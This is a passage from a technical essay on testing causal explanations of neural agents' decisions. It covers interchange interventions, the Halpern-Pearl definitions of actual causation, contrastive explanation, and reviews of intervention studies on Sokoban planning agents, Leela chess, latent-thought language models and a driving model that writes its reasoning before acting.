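The missing interaction can be measured directly. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the output when we set the upstream site to $u$ and the downstream site to $v$, with 0 standing for a site's ordinary value. The test computes

$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

$T$ is 0 if the downstream site has the same effect whether or not we have changed the upstream one. In the lava table, we count turning as 1 and going forward as 0. If only value matters, $T = 1 - 0 - 1 + 0 = 0$. If either is enough to cause a turn, $T = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$.

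Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the circuit GPT-2 small uses to name the recipient of an object. In the median run, changing an upstream component altered the effect of a downstream one by, on average, only 2.62% of its typical size. The largest deviation in a run was typically 17.4%. They then repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts, and the interaction was below both preregistered limits in all eight sentence templates.

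This result is encouraging for that circuit, with two reservations. The registered plan also included a comparison with components that have no known role in the task. Most of the interactions in that comparison were too close to numerical noise to measure, so Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory. They also fixed the downstream component's output, so the test shows how the two outputs combine but not how the downstream component's own computation would have changed.

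They also tried to predict the missing measurements by fitting a cubic formula to the single swaps. The formula's typical error was 7.45 logits (the units of the network's raw scores), compared with 0.010 for assuming no interaction. So there is no good substitute for running the joint swaps.

A fair comparison between single and joint swaps also requires both to cover the same range of values. When the single swaps covered a wider range, joint swaps appeared in 105 of the 185 runs to miss something that single swaps could detect. When the ranges matched, this happened in only 9 runs.

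### States the agent never enters

A swap can leave a network in a state that no input would produce. The result is then only weak evidence about the agent's ordinary behaviour, whether the swap succeeds or fails. A success may depend on a pathway that never operates in practice, as it did when a swap set $q$ to 0.5.

Some unusual states are harmless. *Parasite Features* reports that Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures, which lie in directions that don't affect the network's behavior, from pernicious ones, which activate something that stays inactive in ordinary runs.

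A useful control is to measure how far each mixed state lies from the nearest ordinary one and report the score separately for near and distant states. If the explanation succeeds only in distant states, we should not use it to explain ordinary decisions. If it fails only in distant states, we can keep it for ordinary situations but should not rely on it to predict the effect of large internal changes.

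A check for unfamiliar states would miss a parasite feature that moves a run into a state the network often enters with other inputs. Copying a layer's entire activation from a real run, as *Markovian Circuit Tracing* does in some of its swaps, avoids mixtures within that layer. But it also copies everything else the layer contains, so it can't show which variable caused the effect.

### The order in which to run the controls

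The first three controls below can show that an alignment isn't worth studying further, so they should come before the more expensive ones.

1. **Fix the choices in advance.** Write down the explanation, its rivals, the class of maps and the score that would count as a pass. Start with single units, then try rotations, and use more flexible maps only if both fail.
2. **Repeat the search where it should fail.** Run it on untrained networks of the same design. Then run it on the trained agent with a false explanation, for example that the colour of the floor decides whether the agent turns. If either scores about as well as the real explanation, use a more restricted map.
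3. **Freeze the alignment and change the situation.** Test it on new pairs first, and then on something that played no part in the search, such as pits.
4. **Copy the whole site, then remove it.** Suspect an idle pathway if one direction has a larger effect than the whole site, or if the agent behaves normally without the site.
5. **Run the rivals.** Use the swaps on which they disagree, and copy different parts of the site from different sources to see whether it holds one variable or several.
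6. **Change linked variables together.** Apply the four-point test to each pair of variables that the explanation connects, with the same range of values for single and joint swaps.
7. **Sort the results by how unusual the mixed states are.** This needs no new runs if the researcher has saved the activations from the earlier steps.

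## What the results allow one to say about a single decision

"It turned because it predicted death" can be a claim about how the agent generally works or about why it turned aside this time. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the difference with smoking. Smoking causes lung cancer in general, but it could still be false that David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for 30 years. Philosophers call causation in a single case token, singular or actual causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*.

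Causal abstraction directly supports the general claim, because it concerns what the agent would do across many inputs and interventions. To explain one decision, we also need the details of the run that produced it and a definition of when one event in the run causes another.

### Testing the run in question

Suppose the agent faced lava without a suit, had an open side path, and took the detour. We can use this run as the base for every swap and try each of the eight inputs as the source.

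| Site | Correct swaps into this run | IIA over all 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted death | 8/8 | 100% |
| Finished choice | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| Lava detector | 6/8 | 75% |
| Unused unit | 2/8 | 62.5% |

The hypothesis that the site holds the finished choice fails only when the source has deadly lava and no side path, so a swap that sends the agent forward is not enough to identify what the site holds.

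An explanation's overall score can also be a poor guide to whether it is true of a single decision. Suppose that during the day an agent decides by predicting whether it will die, but at night it turns away from anything orange. The explanation that it predicts death is then false of the agent in general but true of each daytime decision. An explanation that holds in 99% of runs may still fail in the run that someone wants explained, and an unusual decision is more likely than most to be an exception.

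### When a second alarm is also on

The simplest definition of a single cause is the but-for test, which lawyers also use. One event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. In the run above, predicted death passes this test because the agent would have gone forward if $D$ had been 0.

The test gives a strange result when there is a backup alarm. Suppose the agent leaves the path if either $D = 1$ or a second alarm, $H$, is 1, and both are 1 in this run.

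| $D$ | $H$ | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | leaves the path |
| 0 | 1 | leaves the path |
| 1 | 0 | leaves the path |
| 0 | 0 | goes forward |

Setting either variable alone to 0 doesn't stop the agent from turning, so neither passes the but-for test. But setting both to 0 makes the agent go forward, so it would be odd to conclude that neither had anything to do with the turn.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation to deal with such cases. In its latest version, which Halpern calls the modified definition, the values of one or more variables are an actual cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

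1. The variables had those values in the run, and the outcome occurred.
2. Changing the variables would have prevented the outcome, perhaps while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller set of these variables meets the first two conditions.

$D = 1$ does not meet the second condition by itself, because the only other variable we could usefully hold fixed is $H$, and its actual value of 1 is enough to make the agent leave the path. $D = 1$ and $H = 1$ together meet the condition, and neither can be dropped, so they are a joint cause, and predicted death is part of a cause.

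The two earlier versions of the definition count predicted death as a cause because they also let us set other variables to values they did not have, subject to further restrictions. If we set $H$ to 0, the action depends on $D$, so $D = 1$ is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is $H = 1$. Halpern notes that what we call causes in everyday language are often parts of causes under the modified definition. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, and we can avoid it by saying that the prediction and the alarm were each enough to make the agent turn.

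#### An alarm that sounds only when needed

Now suppose the second alarm comes on only if there is deadly lava and $D$ is 0. In the actual run, $D = 1$ and $H = 0$. If we set $D$ to 0, the second alarm comes on and the agent still turns, so predicted death again fails the but-for test.

This has the same structure as a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have done so otherwise, but we still say that Suzy broke the bottle. Her throw is also a cause under the modified definition, because if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Likewise, if we hold $H$ at 0 and set $D$ to 0, the agent goes forward, so predicted death is a cause by itself, not just part of one.

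To apply the definition in an experiment, we copy $D$ from a safe run, hold the site of the second alarm at its value from the base run, and check whether the agent goes forward. Swapping $D$ alone would not reveal its role, as the earlier discussion of linked variables suggests.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that language models contain backup components that take over when researchers disable another component. Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several components were active at once and each was sufficient on its own. More often, each component adds a measurable amount to the output. A change in log odds could then reveal the contribution of predicted death even if the agent takes the same action.

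The computation needed to check every combination of variables grows quickly with the number of variables. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds all actual causes under the modified definition, and shows that it is practical for random yes-or-no models with up to 15 variables. That is enough for the death explanation, but a network has far more activations. Researchers would therefore have to compute actual causes in the high-level model and rely on the abstraction to carry the result over to the network. This works only if they have tested the joint interventions that the definition uses, such as changing $D$ while holding $H$ fixed.

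### How the answer depends on the model

Even with one definition and one network, the answer can depend on which variables we include. Suppose the network contains a unit

$$n = \text{ReLU}(H - D)$$

and the agent leaves the path if $D + n$ is greater than 0. This is the rule "$D$ or $H$" from the first backup case. When both are 1, $n$ is 0, because the network ignores the alarm once it has predicted death.

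If our explanation contains only $D$, $H$ and the action, predicted death is part of a joint cause. If it also contains $n$, we can hold $n$ at its actual value of 0 and set $D$ to 0. The agent then goes forward, so predicted death is a cause by itself, and the alarm is not part of any cause. Both explanations are true abstractions of the network, since the smaller one just leaves out $n$.

Halpern gets the same reversal by adding a variable to a story about a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as a strength because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model better represents what we care about.

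Experiments on a network can settle part of that dispute, since we may add $n$ only if some part of the network plays its role. When both models pass these tests, as they do here, the larger one seems better for explaining a single decision, because it shows that the alarm had no influence on this run. A researcher should still say which model the claim refers to. Beckers and Halpern left open how to apply actual causation across models at different levels of detail.

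#### Links that do not form a chain

Showing that predicted death lowers the estimated value of going forward, and that this value affects the action, does not establish that predicted death affected the action. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

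The lava agent can have the same problem. Suppose thorns grow on the lava tile, and the agent compares the values of its options. The detour is worth 8. Going forward is worth 0 if the agent would die, 5 if there are only thorns, and 10 if the tile is clear. Setting $D$ to 0 raises the value of going forward from 0 to 5, and setting that value to 10 makes the agent go forward. But setting $D$ to 0 does not change the action, because 5 is still less than 8. Testing a claim about the whole chain therefore requires swapping a value at the start of the chain and measuring the effect at the end.

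### "Because" depends on the alternative

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. This explains why she did not leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either.

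*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) expresses this idea in terms of causal models. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we look for a variable whose actual value helped cause what happened and whose different value would have helped cause the alternative. We leave out causes that both outcomes share. For example, suppose a program recognises a bee by its six legs, five eyes, stinger and four wings. The stinger and the four wings explain why it called an image a bee rather than a fly, since a fly also has six legs and five eyes.

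In the run with lava, no suit and an open side path, the explanation depends on the contrast:

| Question | Answer | Swap that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Why the detour rather than forward? | $D$ was 1 rather than 0 | copy $D = 0$, and the agent goes forward |
| Why the detour rather than stopping? | $K$ was 1 rather than 0 | copy $K = 0$, and the agent stops |

Predicted death does not explain why the agent took the detour rather than stopping, because $D$ is 1 in both cases. The side path does not explain why the agent did not go forward, because closing the path while $D = 1$ would only have made it stop. The observer's remark that the agent "turned away from lava" suggests a contrast with going forward, so predicted death is the right kind of explanation.

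The lava and the missing suit are also answers to that question, since changing either would have sent the agent forward. We would normally mention the lava first. Miller describes a similar case from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which a barn burns down after someone drops a cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, but barns that don't burn have oxygen too. If the agent almost never wears a suit, the missing suit is a normal condition, like the oxygen in the barn.

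Other questions compare two runs that both took place. Someone might ask why the agent took the detour today but walked over the lava yesterday, when it was wearing a suit. An interchange intervention suits this question, with today's run as the base and yesterday's as the source. If copying only $D$ from yesterday's run into today's makes the agent walk forward, the difference in predicted death is enough to explain the difference in action.

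### Prediction, perception and value

So far, the swaps show that a variable with the mechanisms of $D$ affected the decision. We call it predicted death because that is its name in the explanation. The variable might instead represent danger in the scene or a low estimate of the value of going forward. Three further tests distinguish between these possibilities.

**Changing the imagined action** can help distinguish a prediction about a specific action from a general danger signal. The prediction for stepping forward should differ from the prediction for taking the side path. If the agent plans, we can feed each action to the transition model and compare the results. If it doesn't plan explicitly, we can look for a separate variable for each direction and move the lava from the tile ahead to the side path. The variable for going forward should change from 1 to 0, and the variable for the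 side path should change from 0 to 1. A general danger signal would be on in both scenes.

A detector for "deadly lava ahead" could pass the first test without predicting anything. To check for this, we can retrain the transition model on experience in which lava is solid ground, leaving the parts that recognise lava and choose actions unchanged. If the variable is a prediction made with the world model, it should change to 0 and the agent should walk on, but if it only recognises lava, it should stay at 1. Retraining can also disturb an agent for unrelated reasons, so a second copy of the agent should get the same amount of retraining with lava still deadly.

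A milder version needs no retraining. Suppose the agent has learned separately that ice makes it slide and that lava kills it. We then place it in front of a strip of ice that ends in lava. A model of the dynamics could combine the two facts, whereas a stored list of deadly scenes would have no entry for this scene. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the same point about a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12. Success on new cases would not be conclusive, however, because the agent might have learned some other shortcut that covers them.

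Besides thorns, we can use a deadly tile with a large reward on it to separate predicted death from low value. The agent may step onto the tile, but a variable that predicts death should stay at 1, while one that means "forward is forbidden" should change along with the action. Yetman mentions a related distinction between states that are supposed to fit the world and states that the world is supposed to fit. A prediction is of the first kind and an instruction is of the second.

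The table shows what should happen to a variable that starts at 1 in front of deadly lava.

| Change | Prediction of death | Perception of danger | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine the side path instead of going forward | becomes 0 | stays 1 | becomes 0 |
| Make lava harmless in the learned dynamics | becomes 0 | stays 1 | becomes 0 |
| Put a large reward on the deadly tile | stays 1 | stays 1 | becomes 0 |

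These tests identify what the variable stands for. We still need swaps at the same site to show that the agent uses it.

### Whether causal role is enough

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, a state needs beyond carrying information to represent something. On theories that equate representation with carrying information, a probe gives relevant evidence, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that a probe is not enough. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, a sufficiently good decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

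The lava networks show that the information a unit carries about $D$ is little evidence of whether the network uses that unit. If the eight inputs are equally likely, the uncertainty about $D$ is 0.81 bits. Knowing $h_1$ removes all of it, but so does knowing the unused unit $h_3$. Knowing the lava detector's value removes 0.31 bits.

Yetman therefore adds conditions about use. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The unused unit fails because nothing depends on it. The lava detector is harder to exclude because it carries some information about death and helps the agent avoid dying. But its swaps fail when the source has lava and the suits differ, which counts against it.

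Yetman and Harding disagree about whether a representation must also be able to misrepresent, a condition we applied to $h_1$ earlier. Harding includes it because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that someone who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, so an accurate representation can also explain failure. The dispute matters little for the lava agent because a prediction, unlike some other states, can be wrong, so we should require that $D$ can be wrong.

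A more serious worry is that causal role is too easy to have. Yetman quotes William Ramsey's complaint that researchers call almost anything between a network's input and output a representation, which makes the word "utterly vacuous". Geiger and colleagues are more sympathetic to causal role and suggest that part of a network can inherit its content from the variable it implements, but they also want explanations to hold up in new situations. The three tests above address both concerns. They still examine causal role, but in addition to the eight original inputs, they cover what the variable responds to when actions, dynamics and rewards change.

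The claim that the agent *believed* it would die is stronger. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for belief-like states, which a state can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. For the lava agent, coherence could mean that it does not give dying a 90% chance and surviving a 90% chance after the same step, and uniformity could mean that it represents death in lava and death in a pit in the same way. Swaps mainly provide evidence about use.

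*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that if belief only requires having the right dispositions, some existing AI systems have beliefs. On Eric Schwitzgebel's view, however, a system without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer. Interchange interventions cannot show which theory of belief is right. We can still say that a system "predicted" something without settling this, because we already use the word for weather models and for Dreamer's continue head.

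It does matter whether the prediction was active at the time. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a system can have without their being active, from occurrent ones. A world model that would predict death if someone ran it forward has only a dispositional attitude. The observer's remark is true only if the prediction occurred before the turn and affected it.

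### What each result supports

The sentences below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Sentence | Result it requires |
|---|---|
| "Death can be decoded from the agent's state." | A probe succeeds on new runs, and does better than on the raw input or an untrained network. |
| "The agent uses this part of its state." | Changing the site alters the action more than random changes of the same size. |
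| "The agent generally works as the death explanation describes." | Swaps on new pairs match the explanation, including those where its rivals disagree, and the controls do not undermine the result. |
| "This state helped cause the turn." | In this run, the state is an actual cause or part of one, according to a stated model and definition. |
| "It turned rather than going forward because of this state." | In this run, changing the state to $D = 0$ sends the agent forward, if necessary with a backup held at its actual value. |
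| "It turned because it predicted death." | The previous result holds, and the state also passes the tests with imagined actions, learned dynamics and rewards. |
| "It turned because it believed it would die." | All of this, plus whatever else the preferred theory of belief requires. |

A claim about one run can be true even if the general claim is false. For example, "It turned because it predicted death" could be true of a daytime run by the agent that predicts death only by day. But without broader testing, we would have little reason to trust the labels we put on its activations.

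For the first lava network, the results allow us to say at most "It turned rather than going forward because of this state". But $h_1$ is $\text{ReLU}(L - S)$, which doesn't depend on an imagined action or on learned dynamics, so strictly we should say that the agent turned because it registered deadly lava ahead.

The results can support the full claim that the simple planner described earlier turned because it predicted death. Its continue flag depends on the imagined action and the transition model, and a reward on the tile would change the score of going forward without changing the flag. The claim holds if the flag for going forward is 0 and setting it to 1 in that run makes the planner go forward.

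## What interventions have shown in trained agents and world models

We built the lava networks, so we knew which explanation was true of them. Nobody knows this in advance for a trained agent. Most researchers have studied trained agents with interventions that are easier to run than interchange interventions. The most detailed work is on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which one wrong move can make a level unsolvable.

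### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network, plays the game well. It has no separate world model, and nobody programmed it to search. It solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move, which suggests planning, but learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

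In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues looked for the plan inside a DRC agent. The agent has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, with each pass called a tick. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid, so researchers can look for information about a square at that square's position.

The proposed explanation has two variables for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The values for all the squares make up a plan. The agent counts as planning only if it forms such plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

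Linear probes recovered both variables much better from the agent's activations than from the picture of the board. Each activation probe had 160 weights and read the 32 activations at a single square. Letting probes read the surrounding squares hardly improved those that read the activations, but greatly improved those that read the board. This suggests that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square.

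The researchers then decoded the plan as it formed. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the decoded plan first followed an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, the decoded plan matched its later behaviour better with each of the 15 extra ticks. During training, the agent did not benefit reliably from extra time until the probes could decode its plans well.

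The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it consists of examples. A decoded plan that switches from a blocked route to an open one would look the same whether the agent compared the two routes or its representation of the blocked one faded.

#### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent acts on its plan, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. In one kind of level the agent had to walk along the route, and in the other it had to push a box along it. They drew 25 levels of each kind and made eight rotated or mirrored versions of each level.

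They changed the activations $g$ at a square by adding the vector $w_k$ that the probe had learned for value $k$:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They added the vector for "never" along the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had made that move. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar length.

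| Layer edited | Walking, probe vectors | Walking, random vectors | Pushing, probe vectors | Pushing, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did better in every case, but the random vectors also sent the agent the long way surprisingly often. The random vectors' success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points on the walking levels. Some of them presumably put the agent off the short route without representing anything in particular. The third-layer result for pushing a box is therefore the clearest, because random vectors almost never worked there.

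In the examples that the researchers decoded after an intervention, the plan followed the long route, including through squares they had not edited. This suggests that the intervention changed the plan and not just the next move.

#### What the added vectors leave open

The added vectors came from probes rather than from another run, so these were not interchange interventions. A probe's vector only points in a direction that helps distinguish the classes. Adding it may produce activations that never occur in ordinary play. It also leaves the old value in place, so a square that already held "right" might end up holding both "right" and "down".

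The researchers also suppressed the short route throughout the episode by intervening on many squares at once. The result shows what the agent does while the intervention keeps that route out of its plan, but not that changing the plan at one moment would be enough.

An interchange version would need a source run in which the agent plans the long route without intervention, for example because a wall blocks the short one. We would copy the plan variables from that run into a run without the wall. If the explanation is correct, the agent should set off along the long route, at least until it can replan from its next observation. Copying the variables from a run where the wall doesn't block the short route should not change the agent's behavior.

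The experiment supports the claim that the agent uses these parts of its state to choose its route, but it gives no IIA score and doesn't establish that the two variables per square are a causal abstraction of the network.

### Edits on ordinary levels

Levels with exactly two routes are unusual. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar DRC agent on a standard set of hard levels. Their probe for the direction of box pushes predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

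Their edit was more precise than adding a whole vector. If $h$ is the activation and $p$ is the probe's vector for the desired direction, the edit makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score $p \cdot h$ to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The table shows how often the agent then did what the edit specified.

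| Edited variable | Average over directions | At least one of three directions works |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The researchers report the right-hand column because the agent seems to resist pushes that would ruin the level, so a failure may mean the agent rejected a bad move. But allowing three tries would raise the score even without such resistance. If each try worked independently with probability 0.493, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. For the agent's own moves, the same calculation gives 20%. The average is therefore more informative, and it shows that editing a box's direction works about half the time.

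The very low score for the agent's own moves seems to conflict with the success of over 90% on Bush and colleagues' walking levels. The likely reason, according to a later study of the network, is that information about the agent's own path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. On the walking levels, the agent had to walk to the boxes before it could push any. The edits also differed, since Bush and colleagues changed many squares at once.

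When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it, so a test that checked only whether the agent eventually solved the level could miss the effect. The researchers suspect that the unedited squares still held information that contradicted the edit.

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for signs that the agent compares the values of several plans, and found very little. A probe for plan value failed, and the benefit of extra time did not track how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. They conclude with low confidence that the agent does not search in this sense. They also found that it sometimes walks in circles before committing itself, and that its decoded plan changes 60% faster during these circles.

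### How the Sokoban plan is made

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to explain how this network builds its plan. They inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state, each a grid with one number per square, and classed 59 as path channels. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

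To check the classification, they erased what a group of channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current observation. This keeps the activations closer to normal than setting them to zero throughout. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3%.

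They then edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. The edit succeeded in 99.7% of cases for the channels that pass the next action to the output, 86.3% for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels. As in the earlier study, an edit counted as a success if any alternative action worked. The 99.7% result is the least interesting because those channels hold the finished choice. The result for the box channels is more informative about the plan.

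#### A test of the links between variables

The experiment most relevant to the observer's remark about lava concerns blocked routes. According to the researchers, the network extends a route one square at a time. When the route meets a wall, the wall square gets a negative number, which spreads back along the route and erases it so that another route can replace it.

If so, making the negative number positive should stop the erasure. The researchers made this change at moments from 512 levels when a planned square next to a negative square had just lost more than half its activation. The planned square kept its activation in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for near moves. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative numbers in the near-move channels, such as choosing between competing routes. In one level they examined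 closely, the edited network planned a route through the wall and failed to find the correct one.

This experiment tests a link between internal variables, which IIA alone does not. It supports the claim that the agent dropped a route because its state marked the route as blocked. This claim is similar in form to saying that an agent turned aside because it predicted death, although the experiment mainly measured the agent's plan, not its move.

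#### Does the agent prefer the shortest route?

The agent might choose a route because it is the shortest, or because it is the first to connect a box to a target. Both explanations normally predict the same route, because the network extends routes at a steady pace and shorter ones connect first.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether a network chose a route because it was the shortest by starting the network with two unfinished plans already in its hidden state. One route was 13 squares long and the other was 7. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter. In this level, "because it was the shortest" is therefore the wrong explanation, even though it would predict the agent's ordinary behaviour well. The researchers tested only one level this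 way.

Their account also helped repair a failure outside the training conditions, which is the kind of success in new situations that we earlier asked of a good explanation. On larger boards, long routes faded before they could connect, and the original network solved a zigzag level only up to a size of 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 allowed it to solve versions up to 25 × 25.

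The researchers found similar channels and ways of extending routes in four other trained copies. Their account explains much of how the agent chooses a route, but they could not interpret 21 of the channels in the main network, and they can't yet explain when it switches from one box to another.

### Chess: a computation that may not decide the move

Jenner and colleagues' study of Leela was an early attempt to show look-ahead in a network that had not been trained for research. Besides the main result described earlier, they found a way that the future move could affect the present one. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability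 of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

The puzzles were atypical. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* later found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this depends heavily on the position.

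*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* raises a more serious problem for explanations of single moves. It applies Leela's output stage to each layer's activations to show what the network would play if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer chose the winning move but the full network did not. Many of these winning moves were sacrifices, which Leela usually replaced with quiet moves.

Look-ahead also worked in the puzzles that Leela failed to solve. Copying activations from altered positions had a similar pattern of effects to that in the solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker. In 63.4% of the unsolved puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward step, so a late computation had overridden it. When the researchers shifted the activations away from the late layers' bias toward safe play, Leela found the winning move in 71.7% of the unsolved puzzles.

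A computation can therefore affect the probability of a move without deciding which move the network plays. In these puzzles, Leela computed part of the winning line, but that line was not why it played its move. Similarly, a lava agent might correctly predict death, and the prediction might make stepping forward less likely, but something else could still determine the action.

### Silent reasoning that carries little about the board

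In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) tested whether the internal vectors of models like Coconut, often called latent thoughts, are the reasons for the models' answers. The test used a language model with 14 billion parameters that produces four such vectors before it names a chess move.

Kshirsagar ran the model normally and under five manipulations, before and after a stage of reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of legal moves on 100 positions.

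| What fills the four positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector, averaged over 30 other boards | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same length as the fixed one | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with a shorter sequence | 44% | 57% |
| Padding, with the original sequence length | 39% | 53% |
| Exact zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the thoughts with content unrelated to the board made no clear difference. Replacing them with zeros caused a collapse, but the model never receives an exact zero vector in training or normal use. The collapse shows that the model can't handle this unfamiliar input, and is only weak evidence that it needs its thoughts or of what information it normally takes from them.

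None of the manipulations replaced the thoughts on one board with those from another single board. Such a swap would probably have changed little, because the thoughts were almost the same on every board, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. A vector that barely varies can hardly explain why the model plays different moves on different boards. Small differences could matter in principle, but replacing the thoughts with an averaged vector removed them without changing legality.

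Legality is a coarse measure, however. With random vectors, the trained model played the same move as before on 91% of boards, so the manipulation may have changed some moves without making them illegal. Some of these changes may be numerical noise, since the same model scored 61% in one normal evaluation and 58% in another. The model also matched a chess engine's top-ranked move only about 10% of the time, close to the rate for random legal moves. The study is therefore better evidence of how this model avoids illegal moves than of how a good player chooses between legal ones. It also used only one training run.

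Researchers disagree about how to read such results. Kshirsagar discusses Switch, a similar system for mathematics. On problems that Switch had solved using its latent steps, zeroing those steps lowered accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping them lowered it by 19.0 points, and replacing them with random vectors of matching length lowered it by 9.5 points. The researchers who built Switch concluded that the latent steps are useful. I think the drop from random vectors is their best evidence, because it is less likely than the drop from zeroing to be caused by an unfamiliar input. It also suggests that some systems rely on their latent steps more than others.

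### Written reasoning and the action that follows it

Other agents write their reasoning before they act. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, studied a driving model that receives images and a prompt, writes a short analysis and then acts. It gives a navigation command in one task and draws a path to a target in another.

The experiment kept the images and the model fixed and replaced the model's analysis with either a fixed text that did not match the scene or the same analysis with its direction words randomly inverted. The table gives the F1 score for the command, which combines precision and recall, and the average distance between the predicted and the correct path.

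| Written analysis | Command F1 | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Mismatched text | 11.84% | 2.00 m |
| Own text with inverted directions | 16.80% | 1.88 m |

The command clearly depends on the written analysis, while the path hardly does. In a further measurement, replacing the analysis with meaningless padding lowered the log probability of the correct command by 1.81 on average, or a factor of about six in probability, but lowered that of the path by only 0.09. So even within one model, "it acted on its reasoning" can explain one kind of output well and another poorly.

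The result for commands has the same weakness as a swap of the finished choice. If the analysis ends with "the car should turn left," the model may just copy that direction. Inverting the direction words shows that the model follows them, but not that it uses the scene description that led to them. Changing the description while leaving the direction words alone could test this. Scoring how often the command matches the replacement text would also help, since a low F1 shows only that the command was wrong.

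Lin and colleagues also reversed the order, so that the model acted first and explained afterwards. An explanation written after an action cannot have caused it, yet the F1 score rose to 74.50%. That model was trained differently, but a model trained on both orders also scored higher when it acted first (74.04%) than when it explained first (71.71%). As with Dreamer's imagined trajectories, we need to know when a computation happens before we can cite it as a reason. The driving data are proprietary, so these figures are hard for others to reproduce.

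### Explaining success without opening the network

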